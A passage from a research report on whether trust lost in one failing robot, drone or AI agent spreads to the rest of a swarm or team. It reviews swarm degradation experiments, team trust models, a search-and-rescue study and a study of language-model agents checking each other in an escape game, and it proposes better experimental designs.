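*The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which each person judged swarms with different levels of degradation. People were less willing to rely on a more degraded swarm, even when the analysis controlled for the number of targets it found. They also thought that more degraded swarms held together and avoided obstacles less well, found fewer targets and explored the terrain less efficiently.

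Capiola and colleagues interpret the lower willingness to rely on the swarm, and the lower ratings for finding targets and exploring, as support for system-wide trust. Failures of some robots did lower trust in the whole swarm. But this is not clear evidence of a pull-down effect, because the ratings cover the degraded robots as well as the healthy ones. Trust in the swarm could fall even if people trusted every healthy robot as much as before.

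The lower trust may also be justified. A swarm that has lost half its robots and still finds as many targets as an intact one has fewer robots left to lose. Losing half of its remaining 128 robots would leave it with 64. People who expect further losses have good reason to prefer the intact swarm for the next search.

Experimenters could test whether distrust spreads to healthy robots by offering people a choice between two swarms of 128 working robots, one newly launched and the other left over from a swarm of 256. If people know the survivors have no hidden damage, a preference for the new swarm would be a pull-down effect. The cause of the losses would also matter, and Hamdan and colleagues suggest comparing damage from the terrain with an enemy's corruption of the swarm's algorithms. Corrupted software could affect the survivors, so people would be right to distrust them more in that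 case.

Capiola and colleagues recommend that designers show operators both how well a swarm is performing and how healthy it is, so that operators don't abandon a swarm that still works or trust one that is failing. Performance shows whether the swarm is doing its job now, and health helps predict whether it will keep doing it.

### Trust in the members and trust in the team

A similar distinction applies to teams of people and machines. Two papers from the same 2025 conference deal with how trust in individual members combines into trust in the whole. *From Parts to Whole* (2025) covers trust in both AI and humans. *Trust in the Team as a Function of Trust in Individual Agents* (2025) presents a model of that relationship and work to validate a rating scale.

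This sum derives trust in the team from trust in its members, which is the reverse of system-wide trust. Suppose a person trusts each of four teammates at 80 out of 100, and trust in one falls to 40 after a failure. If trust in the team is the average, it falls to 70 even though trust in the other three is still 80. Distrust has spread only if the person then uses this lower opinion of the team to judge the other three. A researcher who measures only trust in the team cannot tell whether that happened.

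In another study by Chung and Yang, also summarised by Purdue University, leaders of mixed teams kept stable trust in humans. Their trust in AI agents fell when the agents had low ability, and was even more sensitive to low integrity. Leaders gave humans a basic level of trust because they saw them as adaptable, but judged agents mainly by efficiency and obedience. An AI agent's failure may therefore lower trust in a team more than a human's would, even before distrust spreads.

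Robbins-Roth, Carmody and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human-Agent Teaming*, studied how people feel when one member of a team lets them down. Participants spent an hour on a simulated search-and-rescue mission with four autonomous agents, one of which violated their trust twice. Depending on the condition, individual agents, the full team or nobody then tried to repair the trust. The participants' written reflections covered emotional reactions, changes in performance, blame, loss of trust and whether they had expected the violation. These themes were strongly correlated, which fits the idea that feelings play a part in losing trust. As in the airline surveys, though, the feelings may not have come before the loss of trust. The "loss of trust" theme also does not separate distrust of the agent at fault from distrust of the other three.

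If all four agents try to repair trust by apologising for one agent's error, people may think all four were responsible. Researchers could test this by asking participants to rate their trust in each of the other three agents before and after the apology.

### AI agents that check one another

AI agents can also supervise other AI agents. In the study of language models mentioned earlier, Chen had three copies of a model play an escape game with a scripted partner. Each agent held one part of a four-part password and could pay a coin to check a part that belonged to someone else. Chen concludes that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to an early failure by rechecking the whole team, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated on the partner that had failed. Chen bases this on the *share* of checks aimed at the partner. Multiplying the published shares by the average number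 of checks gives a different picture:

| Model | Checks per game of teammates that never failed, partner always right | The same, after the partner's one early failure | The same, after two early failures in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | n/a |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 2.0 | n/a |

By this rough estimate, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Chen describes as targeting the culprit, increased its checking of innocent teammates the most, while Sonnet did not increase it. After two failures in a row, both Claude models aimed more than half of their checks at the faulty partner. Some of the wider checking may have been sensible, because the agents never saw directly who had made an error and a wrong password showed only that at least one part was wrong. The samples were small, with 10 runs for each pattern of failures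 and 5 in which the partner was always right. The study tested language models in one artificial game, so it is not evidence about how people respond to a faulty drone.

### Evidence from deployed drones

Neither these studies nor the earlier experiments with gauges and simulated drones observed operators of deployed drones. The interviews with six drone operators described earlier did not test whether distrust spreads. This report therefore has no field evidence, from routine operations or accidents, that one drone's failure changed how operators treated the others.

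Pilots have begun to fly beside autonomous aircraft outside simulators. The U.S. Air Force flew autonomous platforms with an F-16C and an F-15E during a training event at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Events like this could supply the missing data if researchers recorded which aircraft the pilots checked, overruled or stopped using after a failure.

Collecting enough cases would take many flights. If each drone fails on one flight in 200, only about 2% of missions with four drones will include a failure, so 500 missions would produce about ten. Real failures are also less likely than simulated ones to be independent, so a pilot who becomes wary of every drone may be right. Researchers would need to know both why each drone failed and what the pilot did next to tell a pull-down effect from good judgement.
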